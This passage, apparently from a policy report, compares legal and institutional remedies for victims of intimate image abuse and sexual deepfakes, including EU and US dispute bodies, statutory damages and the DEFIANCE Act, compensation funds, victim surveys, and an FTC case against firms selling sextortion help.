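Ninety days is too long for victims of intimate image abuse, but it is a maximum, and Article 21 allows a body to decide these cases within a day or two. The platform would have to hand over the post just as quickly, and the default decisions suggest that platforms often don't hand it over at all. If the platform had not answered within 24 hours, the body could decide from the victim's own screenshot.

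A victim may be worse off if a platform ignores her report than if it refuses it. Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers disputes about decisions, so the platform could argue that it has not yet made one. The rule exempts platforms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover, probably including some sites devoted to stolen nudes. It also does not cover private messaging, such as a class group chat.

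A favourable decision can help a victim even if the platform refuses to comply. Once an independent body has sent the platform a reasoned decision, the platform can hardly claim that it did not know the image was illegal, and that knowledge can make it lose its exemption from liability. The decision could therefore strengthen a lawsuit or a complaint to the national regulator, but the victim would have to bring one to benefit.

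Article 21 probably does more for people who lose lawful posts than for victims whose reports fail. An adult performer whose video was removed after a stalker reported it needs someone independent to look at her evidence of consent. She can often wait some weeks for a correct answer, although she loses income meanwhile. American law gives her no equivalent. In Europe, a victim of a sexual deepfake whose report fails would usually do better to ask a trusted flagger to send a new notice, because platforms must give trusted flaggers' notices priority.

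### Two narrower bodies

The US Copyright Office opened an online tribunal, the Copyright Claims Board, in 2022. It superficially resembles British Columbia's tribunal. The board decides copyright claims of up to $30,000 from written submissions, and people can use it without a lawyer. Filing costs $100, paid in two parts.

The respondent can opt out within 60 days of receiving the papers, without giving a reason, and the Board then dismisses the claim. The claimant can still sue in federal court, but that is what she was trying to avoid, and an abuser who knows she cannot afford a lawsuit has a strong incentive to opt out. Congress allowed this because the US Constitution protects the right to a jury trial and to a judge independent of the government, and a respondent who stays in agrees to give up both.

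The Board has other gaps for victims of AI-generated abuse. The person in a deepfake rarely owns any copyright in it. The Board does not hear claims against people who live abroad, such as an operator in Minsk, and it can order someone to stop only if he agrees. However, uploaders can ask it for damages from someone who lied in a copyright notice. That might include the stalker who had a performer's work removed that way, though he too could opt out.

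Meta's Oversight Board has the opposite strengths. It is a panel of outside experts that reviews decisions on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta created the Board and funds it through a trust. Meta has promised to carry out every ruling on an individual post unless doing so would break the law. But the Board chooses its own cases and takes very few of the appeals it receives.

In July 2024 Meta's Oversight Board ruled on AI-generated nudes of two public figures, an Indian woman and an American woman. When a user reported the Indian woman's picture on Instagram, Meta closed the report automatically because nobody had reviewed it within 48 hours, then closed the user's appeal in the same way. It removed the picture only after the Board took up the case. Meta had already added the American woman's picture to a bank of images that its software blocks, partly because the press had reported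 on it. The Board pointed out that many deepfake victims are not famous and cannot rely on press coverage.

The ruling came more than three months after the Board announced the cases, so it did not speed up removal, but it was useful because it showed how Meta's process had failed. The Board also recommended that Meta replace "derogatory" with "non-consensual" in its rule on sexualised edited images, because "non-consensual" describes the wrong better. A victim cannot count on such a body to choose her case, but it can persuade a platform to change a rule that affects thousands of others.

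| | Civil Resolution Tribunal | Article 21 bodies | Copyright Claims Board | Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the other side refuse? | No, though foreign companies may resist | Yes, the decision is not binding | Yes, within 60 days | No, but the Board picks its cases |
| Time | 58 days on average in 2024/25 | Up to 90 days, or 180 if complex | Starts with a 60-day opt-out period | Usually up to 90 days |
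| Cost to the complainant | Free for protection orders | Free or nominal | $100 | Free |
| Can it order removal? | Yes | It can only recommend it | Only if the respondent agrees | Yes, on Meta's platforms |
| Can it award damages? | Up to C$75,000 | Not in a binding way | Up to $30,000 | No |

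## Fixed damages and the problem of collecting them

A removal deadline can get a picture off a platform, but it doesn't compensate the victim. She usually has to sue for money, and several legislatures have tried to make suing more worthwhile by setting in advance the sum a winner receives. This is called statutory damages, or "liquidated damages" in some American statutes.

Compensatory damages repay a loss that the claimant proves, such as therapy bills, missed wages or distress. Punitive damages are added to punish a defendant who behaved especially badly. Statutory damages replace compensatory damages. The claimant still has to prove that the defendant broke the law, but not how much harm it caused her.

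### Why a law fixes the sum

Victims can't document much of the loss from a deepfake. A girl can produce her therapist's invoices, but she will never find out which employer searched for her name and chose someone else. If she claims for distress, the other side's lawyers can usually ask for her medical records and question her about other problems she had that year.

A fixed sum lets a victim seek damages without proving her actual losses. In *Aaron v. Ferrell*, in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama, Lakeshia Aaron sued the woman she held responsible after her private video circulated in a Facebook group chat in 2022. She gave up any claim for actual losses and asked for the $150,000 that federal law provides, plus her legal costs.

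A fixed sum should also make it easier to find a lawyer. American lawyers often take injury cases for a share of the winnings, and with a fixed sum they don't have to guess how much a jury will award for a humiliating picture. Legislators also hope that a large sum will deter people from making or sharing the pictures.

### The 2022 federal right

Congress gave victims a federal claim over real intimate images in 2022. Under the U.S. Code's *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*, a person can sue anyone who disclosed such an image of her while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that she had not consented. She can recover either her actual losses or $150,000, plus reasonable legal fees. The court can also order the defendant to stop disclosing the image and can protect her anonymity.

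The statute defines "disclose" as to transfer, publish, distribute or make accessible. This avoids most of the doubt about whether private messages are covered, which remains under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. In Aaron's case, sharing in a group chat was enough. Sending someone a picture does not count as consent for them to pass it on. The right to sue has exceptions for matters of public concern and for good-faith reports to the police, so a newspaper that posted the photograph of a humiliated prisoner would have a defence under this statute that it lacks against a removal request.

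The main gap in the law is deepfakes. The statute protects someone whose body appears "in whole or in part" in the image, and the image must show either sexual conduct or the uncovered body of an identifiable person. A fake nude shows the victim's face on a naked body that is not any real person's. A court could treat the face as part of her body and the whole picture as an image of her, but a defendant could reasonably argue that the nudity is not hers.

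### The DEFIANCE Act

The *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, which the U.S. Senate passed on 13 January 2026, is meant to close that gap. It would let the person shown in a sexual deepfake sue anyone who knowingly shared it, held it intending to share it, or asked for it and received it. The victim could also sue someone who made the deepfake but showed it to nobody, if the maker knew or recklessly ignored that the victim had not consented and would probably be harmed. Labelling the picture as fake would not affect the right to sue, whereas the TAKE IT DOWN Act leaves the effect of such a label unclear.

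The fixed sum would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the conduct was connected to actual or attempted sexual assault, stalking or harassment. The victim could instead claim her actual losses plus the defendant's profits. She would only have to prove his gross revenue to establish the profits, and he would have to prove any deductions. This rule matters most when the defendant is a business that sells fakes, since she has no access to its accounts. The court could also award punitive damages and order the defendant to delete the picture.

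She would have ten years to sue from when she discovered the violation or turned 18, whichever came later. Someone who made a fake of a 14-year-old could therefore be sued until she was at least 28. The court could let her use a pseudonym, seal filings that identify her, and keep the images in its own custody so that the defendant's lawyers could not circulate copies.

The New Jersey girl probably could not sue under the act over the picture made in 2023. American courts presume that a new liability does not apply to earlier conduct unless Congress provides for it, and the bill has no such provision. She might have a claim if someone shared the picture again after the bill became law.

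The House had still not voted on the bill as of 2 December 2026, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, which tracks the positions of members of Congress. Semblen found eight current members on record in favour, none against, and 525 with no public position. Supporters include OpenAI and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group. The bill lapses if the House does not vote before this Congress ends, and Fight for the Future's campaign page *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* describes December as the last chance before supporters have to start again.

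### Claims against companies

The NO FAKES Act would create the first federal right over AI-generated replicas of a person's voice and likeness and make platforms liable for up to $750,000 per work, according to Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026). Platforms would have to remove replicas that the person portrayed had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Tech Times also reads the bill as requiring platforms to monitor for replicas, which goes well beyond the American removal duty and explains some of the free-speech concern in the Senate.

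*Senate Judiciary Committee Clears No Fakes Act* (Manfredi, 2026) reports that the committee cleared the bill on 18 June 2026. The bill does not appear to have reached a full Senate vote. If enacted, it would give a person whose cloned voice shouts a slur in a posted clip a claim that hardly any other law gives her. It would probably not cover a scam call to one person's mother, because it mainly covers replicas that reach the public.

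Since January 2026, California has let victims sue people who knowingly help to make or spread sexual deepfakes, as well as those who make or spread them. A company that provides a service to a deepfake pornography site, such as hosting or payments, risks liability if it does not stop within 30 days of receiving evidence about the site. A winning claimant can choose a fixed award between $1,500 and $50,000, or up to $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice.

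Minnesota's statute on nudification tools shows how such a law can fail. On Techdirt, Mike Masnick accepts that the state has a legitimate interest in stopping the abuse but objects that the statute also covers images of the inner thigh and applies even if the person pictured consented. A judge refused to suspend it in September 2026, partly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue, but the appeals court blocked it the next month. A narrower law that made lack of consent part of the offence would have been much easier to defend.

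| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Whom the victim can sue | Fixed sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 federal right | In force | Whoever disclosed a real intimate image | $150,000 |
| DEFIANCE Act | Passed by the Senate, no House vote | Whoever made, shared or requested and received a sexual deepfake, or held one to share it | $150,000 or $250,000 |
| NO FAKES Act | Cleared by a Senate committee | People who use an unlicensed replica, and platforms | Up to $750,000 per work for platforms |
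| California's deepfake law | In force | Makers, sharers, and businesses that knowingly help them | $1,500 to $50,000, or up to $250,000 with malice |

### What courts have awarded, and who has paid

American courts have awarded victims of intimate image abuse some enormous sums, mostly over real pictures.

| Date | Award | How the claimant won | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | $1.2 billion | Texas jury | Unlikely, according to her lawyer |
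| April 2025 | $2.3 million | Jury, under federal and Texas law | Not reported |
| July 2025 | $150,000 sought | Judge, under the 2022 federal right | Not reported |
| December 2025 | $75,000 | Federal jury in Florida, over a deepfake | Claimant still trying to collect in September 2026 |
| February 2026 | $4.2 million | Default judgment in New York | Not reported |

The first award went to a woman whose former boyfriend had spread intimate pictures of her. It was $200 million in compensatory damages and $1 billion in punitive damages, more than she had asked for, according to The Star's *US 'revenge porn' victim awarded RM5.57bil in lawsuit against ex-boyfriend* (2023). Her lawyer valued it mainly for the attention it would bring to the problem.

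Latham & Watkins' *Pro Bono Litigators Secure Precedent-Setting Victory* (2025) describes the $2.3 million verdict as apparently the first by a jury under the 2022 right, which had taken effect two and a half years earlier. The defendant had sent explicit photographs to the woman's family and colleagues and built nine websites to publish them. Seven of the firm's lawyers worked on her case for free. Aaron's simpler case, which a judge decided without a jury, took 25 months from filing to ruling. It depended on the account of a friend who had seen the video in the chat but kept no screenshot.

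Veridian Legal's *Victim of Former Friend's Hateful Harassment Campaign Awarded $4.2 Million* (2026) reports that the New York defendant never answered the claim. Someone who ignores a lawsuit seems unlikely to pay the judgment voluntarily. In all these cases, the lack of any report of payment is weak evidence that the defendant didn't pay, because law firms publicise verdicts and payments rarely make news. But a firm that had collected $4 million would have some reason to mention it.

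The Florida case is the best documented of the five and the only one clearly about a deepfake. In October 2024 the rapper Megan Thee Stallion sued Milagro Cooper, a video blogger who had directed her followers to a sexual deepfake of the rapper. Cooper was easy to identify, and Megan Thee Stallion could afford good lawyers. After an eight-day trial, the jury found against Cooper and awarded $50,000 for the deepfake, $15,000 for defamation, $8,000 for emotional distress and $2,000 in punitive damages, according to Particle.news' *Judge Narrows Megan Thee Stallion's Trial Win*.

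Collecting the money has been slow. The judge cut the award to $59,000 because the claimant had not given Cooper the notice that Florida requires before a defamation suit against certain media defendants. In May 2026 the judge restored the full amount. Cooper then asked to delay payment until after her appeal, saying she was self-employed and lacked substantial liquid assets. BET's *Explicit Deepfake Sharing Vlogger Ordered To Pay Megan Thee Stallion $75K* reports that the judge refused, finding no reliable basis for assessing her finances.

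On 11 September the judge let the claimant enforce the judgment in Texas, where Cooper lives. Baller Alert's *Megan Thee Stallion Can Enforce $75K Milagro Gramz Judgment in Texas* explains that the order did not freeze any account or transfer any money. The claimant's lawyers still have to pursue Cooper's bank accounts and income there, and Texas largely protects wages from ordinary creditors. Even a famous claimant with a jury verdict against a named defendant needed nearly two years from filing to get permission to collect there.

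### What a claim is worth

A victim deciding whether to sue can estimate the value of her claim:

Expected value = P(identify) × P(win) × P(collect) × award − cost

Each probability assumes that the previous step succeeded. P(win), for example, is her chance of winning once she knows whom to sue. P(collect) can also stand for the average share of an award that winners receive, which is more realistic because many defendants pay only part of it.

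A victim's expected recovery is the award multiplied by the chances of identifying the uploader, winning and collecting. If those chances are 30%, 60% and 20%, the expected recovery from the $150,000 award is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.2 × $150,000, or $5,400 before costs. These probabilities are only illustrations, because nobody has measured them.

Now suppose it costs $5,000 to identify the uploader and $40,000 to take the case through trial, which would be cheap for a federal lawsuit. Once she has the name, her expected recovery rises to 0.6 × 0.2 × $150,000 = $18,000. That is less than half the cost of the trial, so she still should not sue for the money.

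Reforms help by changing different terms:

| Reform | What changes | Expected recovery before costs |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | $5,400 |
| Higher fixed sum | Award rises to $250,000 | $9,000 |
| A public body discloses the uploader's identity | P(identify) rises to 0.7 | $12,600 |
| Loser pays her legal costs | Adds $45,000 if she wins and collects | $7,020 |
| A defendant who can pay | P(collect) rises to 0.9 | $24,300 |
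| A defendant who can pay, and who pays her legal costs | Both | $31,590 |
| Compensation fund paying $10,000 | Identifying and collecting no longer matter; 80% of claims succeed | $8,000 |

The higher fixed sum would be worth less in practice than it looks in the table, because a victim can collect no more than the defendant has. If the uploader has $20,000 that creditors can reach, the victim gets at most $20,000, whether the court awards that sum or $1.2 billion. Most victims may therefore lose nothing from British Columbia's C$75,000 limit, because few uploaders could pay more.

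Singapore's Commissioner can order disclosure of the uploader's identity. In this example, disclosure more than doubles the expected recovery. It also helps a victim who decides not to sue, since she can take the name to the police or the school.

The 2022 right and the DEFIANCE Act already include fee-shifting, which makes the loser pay the winner's lawyers, but it adds little when the loser has no money. Once the uploader has been identified, a lawyer working for a third of the winnings would expect $6,000 for $40,000 of work. If there is a 90% chance that the defendant can pay, the lawyer's expected share rises to $27,000, still less than the work is worth. The lawyer comes out ahead only if that defendant also owes the legal fees, which raises the expected income to about $48,600. Fixed damages therefore attract lawyers mainly to cases against defendants with money. In the rapper's case,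 her lawyer said that Florida's fee-shifting rule would make Cooper pay the legal bills on the deepfake claim, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, but Cooper was already saying that she could not pay the $75,000.

This gives victims a strong reason to sue someone richer than the uploader. It probably helps explain why the Pennsylvania families sued a private school and several AI companies over pictures that pupils had made. Companies are easy to find and can usually pay, but they are harder to beat in court than a pupil, and platforms have legal immunity for much of what their users post.

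The formula leaves out settlements, which end most civil cases. A boy's parents may own a house and strongly want to avoid a public trial, and fixed damages of $150,000 give the victim's lawyer a clear figure to bargain from. If the parents settled for $15,000 within three months, the victim would do far better than the formula predicts. Settlements are usually private, so nobody knows how often this happens.

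### Paying victims from a fund

A compensation fund would remove the two hardest steps. The victim would prove to an official that someone had made or shared a sexual deepfake of her, and the fund would pay her a set amount. She would not need a lawyer to apply. The fund could then try to recover the money from the abuser, as the South Korean state can recover its deletion costs. In the table, an 80% chance of $10,000 from a fund is worth more to her than a $150,000 claim against a stranger.

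In 2018 the United States Congress created a reserve that makes a single payment, originally $35,000 and adjusted for inflation, to a victim of child sexual abuse material whose images people have traded. Convicted offenders pay into it. The victim does not have to sue each of the hundreds of people who may have the pictures, though a court must first recognise her as a victim. Federal law can treat a realistic fake of an identifiable child as child sexual abuse material, so some schoolgirls shown in sexual deepfakes might qualify. No country appears to have set up a similar fund for adult victims of sexual deepfakes.

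Money is less of an obstacle than it seems. If a fund received as many claims as Australia's eSafety received reports of intimate image abuse in 2022–23, accepted 80% and paid $10,000 on each, it would cost about $72 million a year. This is probably an overestimate, because many of those reports concerned threats that the blackmailer never carried out. FTC fines and the C$100,000 penalty that British Columbia's tribunal imposed on X go to governments, but a legislature could direct such penalties to victims to cover part of the cost. A levy on platforms, like the one that pays for Britain's financial ombudsman, could cover the rest.

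Fraud would be harder to deal with. Anyone can make a fake nude of themselves in seconds, post it from a new account and claim $10,000. A fund would need evidence that is harder for a fraudster to produce than for a genuine victim, such as a police report or a platform's record of who viewed and shared the picture before the claimant reported it. Every such requirement will also put off some genuine victims, which is an argument for a modest payment. At $2,000, fewer people would cheat and the fund could require less evidence, and the payment would still cover some therapy.

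### Do fixed damages deter?

Nobody appears to have measured whether a fixed sum reduces intimate image abuse. Research on crime generally finds that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment, and the likelihood here is low. If, for example, victims identify the uploader 30% of the time, sue one in 20 of those they identify and win 60% of the cases, an uploader faces a 0.9% chance of a judgment. With damages of $150,000 and a fifth of the money collected, he would pay $270 on average. Even without doing this calculation, most 15-year-olds would correctly expect no consequences.

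Even a real judgment may have less effect than its size suggests. After the Miami verdict, Cooper seemed relieved and told reporters she was happy the case was over, according to CBS News' *Jurors rule in favor of Megan Thee Stallion*. The $75,000 award is a lot of money for most people, but she may have feared much worse.

Prison is a more plausible deterrent than damages for people without money. *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that James Strahler received 15 years in September 2026, the first sentence under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. His crimes included threats of violence as well as real and AI-generated sexual images of numerous victims, so his sentence is little guide to what a pupil who made one fake would face. The act also requires courts to order convicted offenders to pay restitution to their victims. The police identify the offender for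 the victim, but she still depends on what a prisoner can pay.

Fixed sums very probably do influence companies. American copyright law sets statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, which probably helps explain why X, in the Michigan audit, acted only on the copyright reports. X can pay a judgment, any copyright owner can find its address, and it receives enough notices for the risk to add up, but none of this is true of a schoolboy.

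### Teenage offenders

The main objection to the sums in the DEFIANCE Act is that they are too high for a teenager. Many offenders in school cases are 14 or 15 and used an app that made the images in a few seconds. If each of the 59 girls in the Pennsylvania case could claim $150,000 from the same boy, he would owe $8.85 million. Neither the 2022 right nor the bill gives judges a range, so the amount appears to be the same for a child as for a man who runs a website of stolen nudes.

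Supporters can reply that the victims are often the same age, and that a picture does as much harm whoever made it. The bill also requires that the defendant knew or recklessly ignored that the girl had not consented, so a boy who was honestly mistaken would not be liable. She can also choose not to sue, or to settle for an apology and the deletion of every copy.

An unpaid judgment remains a debt, so saying that most boys will never pay is a poor defence of fixed damages. American bankruptcy law usually preserves debts for deliberate and malicious injury, so a man of 30 could still owe money for what he did at 15, and the victim would have gained nothing from it. Making his parents pay is only a partial answer, because most states cap what parents owe for their children's deliberate acts, and household insurance usually excludes such acts.

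California's range handles this better than a single figure, because a judge can award a few thousand dollars against a schoolboy who shared one picture and apologised, and $250,000 against someone who acted out of malice. But a range brings back some of the argument over how bad the harm was, which a fixed sum was supposed to avoid. A low fixed minimum, such as Singapore's S$5,000 per image, with judges free to award more, would keep that argument out of the simplest cases.

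### Mass litigation

Fixed sums can also make it profitable to sue people in bulk, as has happened in copyright law. Strike 3 Holdings, which owns adult films, has filed thousands of American lawsuits against people whose internet addresses appeared to have shared its videos. Many defendants settle without a trial because fighting would cost more and bring embarrassing publicity.

A victim of intimate image abuse could not easily do the same. Only the person pictured, or someone acting for a child or for a person who has died or cannot act, can bring the claim, so a company cannot buy up thousands of these claims as it can buy the rights to films. One woman whose picture 300 people reposted could sue all 300, but that probably would not be an abuse of the system if each knew that she had not consented.

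The objection about platforms is stronger. Senator Cynthia Lummis said in 2024 that an earlier version of the DEFIANCE Act was too broad and that companies trying in good faith to remove deepfakes could face a flood of lawsuits, according to Semblen. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, replies that the bill targets the people who make and spread the images, not platforms. But the bill allows claims against "any person" who knowingly discloses a deepfake, which arguably includes a platform that keeps a picture up after the victim has reported it. A defence for platforms that removed the picture within the legal deadline would answer Lummis's objection without taking anything away from victims whose reports a company had ignored.

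*Texas jury awards $1.2 billion in revenge porn case* (2023), by Horvitz & Levy, a Californian law firm that often acts for defendants, calls the award uncollectible and argues that such verdicts help claimants in other cases by making huge sums seem normal. This argument favours fixed damages more than it counts against them. The Texas jury had no statutory sum to guide it and awarded more than the claimant had asked for, whereas a statute that sets damages at $150,000 lets both sides know what the case is worth. The DEFIANCE Act would lose part of this advantage by also allowing punitive damages, with no cap.

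## What victims say helped them

Lawmakers designed most of these remedies around what they expected victims to want. Some researchers have asked victims directly, but little of the evidence concerns sexual deepfakes alone. Most of it covers intimate image abuse of every kind, or online harm in general.

### Ratings and experience in Singapore

*Online Harms in Singapore* (Chew, Soon and Kaur, 2025), a working paper from the Institute of Policy Studies, reports how 600 adults rated 16 remedies for online harm in March 2025. Laws that hold perpetrators accountable ranked highest, with 79% of respondents calling them very or extremely helpful. The share was 77% for both legal powers to take content down and faster removal by social media companies, 75% for laws that let victims seek relief and damages, and 71% for better reporting tools.

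These ratings are weak evidence of what helps victims. The respondents came from an online consumer panel, and 40% said they had experienced no online harm in the past year, so many were rating remedies they had never needed. They also liked nearly everything. Even the lowest-rated item, public education in creative formats, got 63%. With 600 respondents, the margin of error is about three percentage points, larger than the spread among the top four items.

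For the same paper, SG Her Empowerment, a Singapore non-profit, interviewed 12 victims and eight people who help victims, including lawyers, teachers and social workers. Only four of the victims had suffered intimate image abuse, and most of the rest had been harassed. Quick removal was a clear priority for the victims. One woman, whose ex-boyfriend had uploaded several intimate videos of her, reported them to the website herself. Others had hesitated to seek help because they did not know what would happen next, or feared that nobody would believe them or that the press would get their names.

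MDDI announced in 2024 that 8 in 10 people who had reported harmful content to the large platforms had problems with the process, ranging from 78% for the best platform to 86% for the worst. MDDI gave no sample size, and a problem could be anything from a confusing menu to no reply. In SG Her Empowerment's *SHE study reveals 4 in 10 experience online harms in Singapore*, 4 in 10 of the survivors who had not reported to a platform cited worries about inaction or delay as a reason.

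### The work of reporting

Days after Singapore's Online Safety Commission opened, several victims asked for a simpler process, according to AsiaOne's *Online Safety Commission offers hope, but victims want process simplified* (2026). A victim who wants an image taken down, compensation and the name of an anonymous abuser has to fill in three forms. She needs a fourth for the police and another for each platform she reports to, and the 20 platforms listed on the Commission's website all use different formats.

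A victim with the same picture on ten platforms could therefore have to fill in 14 forms. At half an hour each, that would take seven hours, while the picture is getting most of its views. If the picture is intimate, she can go straight to the Commission instead, but she would give up the platforms' six-hour limit.

Each form asks for much the same account and evidence, so a victim has to go back to the pictures every time. Anna K, a 25-year-old who works in education, said that a victim dealing with ten platforms is "basically forced to become a lawyer within a week". A freelancer using the name Brenda Tan, whom someone had threatened with AI-generated sexual images of herself, wanted to write her account once and tick boxes for where to send it. Several victims also asked for an estimated response time, which the Commission does not give. An estimate would not speed anything up, but it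 would cost almost nothing and victims would know when to follow up.

Victims have to fill in reporting forms as well as search for copies of the images. *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation* (2026) cites an earlier test in which even volunteers, who were not in distress, ran into obstacles when they tried to report intimate images to platforms.

### Why victims report

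Umbach, Henry and Beard surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries in mid-2023 for *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025). Of these, 3,189 had experienced some form of intimate image abuse, not only deepfakes. About 39% of the victims had reported it to a platform, the police or another agency, and 31% had told nobody.

| Reason for reporting | Share of those who reported |
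|---|---|
| To get the image taken down | 36.3% |
| To have the perpetrator punished | 32.5% |
| To bring the perpetrator before the legal system | 27.3% |
| To get emotional support | 27.0% |
| To identify the perpetrator | 24.3% |
| To learn about their options | 23.5% |
| To have someone recognise what happened | 20.1% |

Removal was the most common reason for reporting, but nearly two thirds of the people who reported did not name it. Many probably had nothing to remove. Threats were the most common form of abuse in the survey, affecting 14.5% of all respondents, while 12.3% said someone had sent or shown their images to others. A Dutch woman said she could do nothing because nobody had posted anything. Hash matching and British Columbia's protection orders can help someone in her position, but a removal deadline cannot. The researchers did not list compensation as a possible reason,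 so the survey does not show how many people wanted it.

For every action the survey listed, more of the people who tried it called it unhelpful than helpful. The most common action was confronting the perpetrator, often a current or former partner, and people who did this were almost evenly divided on whether it helped.

These survey results are discouraging, but they are weaker evidence about today's remedies than they seem. Respondents described events from any time in their past, some from before their country had a relevant law. The survey also predates the American 48-hour rule, Singapore's Commission and British Columbia's intimate image claims, although Australia's eSafety and South Korea's support centre were already running. A victim may also call a report unhelpful even though the image came down, for instance because she wanted the perpetrator punished.

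### What removal leaves behind

Research on sexual deepfakes is much smaller in scale. For *There is nothing fake about the harm* (2026), Flynn, Eaton and colleagues interviewed 15 Australian victims (11 women and four men) in June 2024, along with ten perpetrators. The victims described anxiety, depression and shame, and one woman had started drinking very heavily.

Several victims feared for their jobs. Someone put sexual deepfakes of one woman on a fake OnlyFans page, and one of her managers followed it, thinking it was her side business. Another woman dreaded a prospective employer's background check. A third, who works with children in a small community, worried that somebody would report her as unfit.

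The abuse can also disrupt a victim's education. In *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026), a 23-year-old student says her peers spread manipulated sexual images showing her face. She came under pressure to resign from every student organisation she belonged to, and her mother told her to give up her degree. She did not go to the police because she thought they could not find the perpetrators and feared that a complaint would attract the press. Even if a platform had deleted the pictures a week later, that would not have restored her place in those organisations.

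Deleting a post does not end the fear that the picture will come back. One of the Australian women said the support she had wanted was knowing that the image was completely gone, which nobody could promise once a few people had it. Another had left social media and group chats. A third lived with constant anxiety because someone might share an image at any time. Young people in Singapore describe the same fear. NUS's *When Everything Goes Online, It's Never Really Gone* (2025), which surveyed 3,000 students and interviewed 20 people, describes a woman who worried that her intimate images could "circulate forever".

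Platforms could ease some of this fear by telling victims when they have added an image's hash to their list and how many attempts to repost it the list has since blocked. Telling them only that a post is gone doesn't address their main worry. Victims should also be able to switch these updates off.

Flynn and colleagues interviewed each person once and did not compare victims whose images were removed with victims whose images stayed up. The interviews therefore show what victims still suffer, but not how much removal helped.

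### Proving that a picture is fake

Victims of sexual deepfakes, unlike victims of leaked photographs, feel they have to prove that the picture is not of them. One of the Australian women did not want to explain this to a male police officer and did not know how to prove it. The man who had sent her the fakes insisted that they were of her and that nobody else would know whether they were. Flynn and colleagues also cite experiments in which people kept relying on deepfakes after learning that they were fake.

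The law can spare victims from having to prove whether an image is real or fake when they make a formal complaint. In Singapore and British Columbia, the same rule covers real and synthetic images, so a victim has to show only that she is the person depicted and did not consent. Under the 2022 American right to sue, whether she has a case can depend on whether the image is real.

A victim's employer and relatives will still want to know whether the picture is real, and an official who does not have to decide that will not tell them. Renae Cheng, a content creator in Singapore, has spent two years dealing with AI-generated TikTok videos that show a stranger kissing and groping her, and she often has to explain them to confused relatives. TikTok told her that the videos broke none of its rules, and they were still online when the Commission opened. A commissioner or tribunal could offer victims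 an optional written finding that an image is synthetic, where the evidence allows one. It should stay optional, because otherwise the lack of a finding would harm victims whose leaked images are real.

### Help from a person

Support services do part of the work for victims. SG Her Empowerment interviewed former clients of SHECARES@SCWO, a Singapore centre that offers counselling and legal help, assists with police reports and court applications, and works with platforms to get material removed. South Korea's centre goes further and searches for copies itself.

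The best outcome figures from such services measure image removal. The 94% removal rate of Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline, for example, does not show how the women were doing afterwards or how many of them would have got the images removed without help.

Interviews suggest that services can help victims pursue takedowns but find it harder to provide emotional support on time. A counsellor at an online harm centre told the Singapore interviewers that clients had reported nude photographs of themselves to Instagram without getting them removed. Someone with a contact at the platform can take such a case further. One woman waited weeks or months for an appointment at a public clinic. It would have helped when she was severely depressed, but by the time she got it she no longer needed it much. Another gave up counselling after her counsellor left the organisation.

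All 12 victims were clients whose cases the centre had closed, so the interviews leave out the many people who never found it. Chew and colleagues cite an earlier Singapore poll in which 57% of respondents did not know where to get help.

### Paying for help

Victims who do not know about free help may pay for it. In October 2026 the FTC sued Digital Forensics Corporation, an Ohio company, along with its owner, Dmitry Belkin, and affiliated businesses that sold help to victims of sextortion. A federal court has temporarily halted the company's activities, according to the FTC (2026). The case is pending, and the details below are the FTC's allegations.

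The companies took at least $60 million from customers. They advertised on Google, YouTube and X to people searching for help, as Johnson (2026) reports in *FTC says ‘sextortion’ protection companies deceived customers about services*. A first package cost between $1,499 and $20,000, and staff then pressed customers to spend thousands more on monitoring. The complaint contrasts what customers bought with what they got:

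| What the companies sold | What the FTC alleges they did |
|---|---|
| Handling the blackmailer and stopping the attack | Changed the victim's account settings to block the blackmailer |
| Tracing the blackmailer's location | Reused saved coordinates, typically in Nigeria or the Philippines |
| Evidence from an investigation | Made up chat transcripts |
| Monitoring for new attacks | Did no monitoring |

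The FBI has long advised victims to ignore and block blackmailers, which costs nothing. Smalley (2026), a reporter for The Record, reports that staff told customers the police would not help. The sales script also played on the fear of fakes by suggesting that a blackmailer could alter a customer's photograph to show sexual acts with children. After each call, staff filled in a form confirming they had used phrases such as "no coming back after this".

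Dissatisfied customers had little success. The companies often refused refunds and sent complaints to a fake copy of the website of the Better Business Bureau, a well-known American consumer complaints service. They also paid Uber drivers to post invented testimonials with staged photographs. On the real site, a customer who had signed a contract in 2023 wrote in August 2026 that they were still paying.

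The cheapest package cost nearly nine times what South Korea's centre spends on wages per person, roughly estimated at US$170. The FBI had already warned about companies selling this kind of help in its 2023 notice *For-Profit Companies Charging Sextortion Victims for Assistance and Using Deceptive Tactics*, and pointed out that police and non-profits help for free.

A competent paid service could still be worth having, because it would do the searching and fill in the forms. But customers cannot judge the quality, because if no picture appears, they cannot tell whether the company prevented it or the blackmailer lost interest. Search engines could reduce the risk by putting official reporting forms and free helplines above the advertisements.

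### Following victims over time

The bodies that run these remedies mostly publish counts of reports, images and removals, not how victims are doing six months later. The scoping review *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence* notes that researchers often group deepfakes with other kinds of image abuse, which makes it hard to establish even how common deepfakes are.

None of the studies described here compares victims who received a remedy with similar victims who did not, or follows the same victims before and after a remedy. The case for fast removal is therefore based on how quickly people view posts and on what victims say they want. Those are good reasons, but they cannot show whether having a caseworker helps a victim's recovery more than having the post removed six hours sooner.

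Comparing victims who got help with those who did not would mislead, because victims with the worst cases have the most reason to seek help. They might still be worse off afterwards, which would make the service look harmful even if it had helped. Random assignment avoids this problem. Withholding removal would be unethical, but a commissioner with too few caseworkers could assign them by lottery among similarly urgent cases, while everyone else went through the ordinary process. Three months later, researchers would ask both groups whether the image had reappeared, how many hours they had spent dealing with it, and how their health and work had been.

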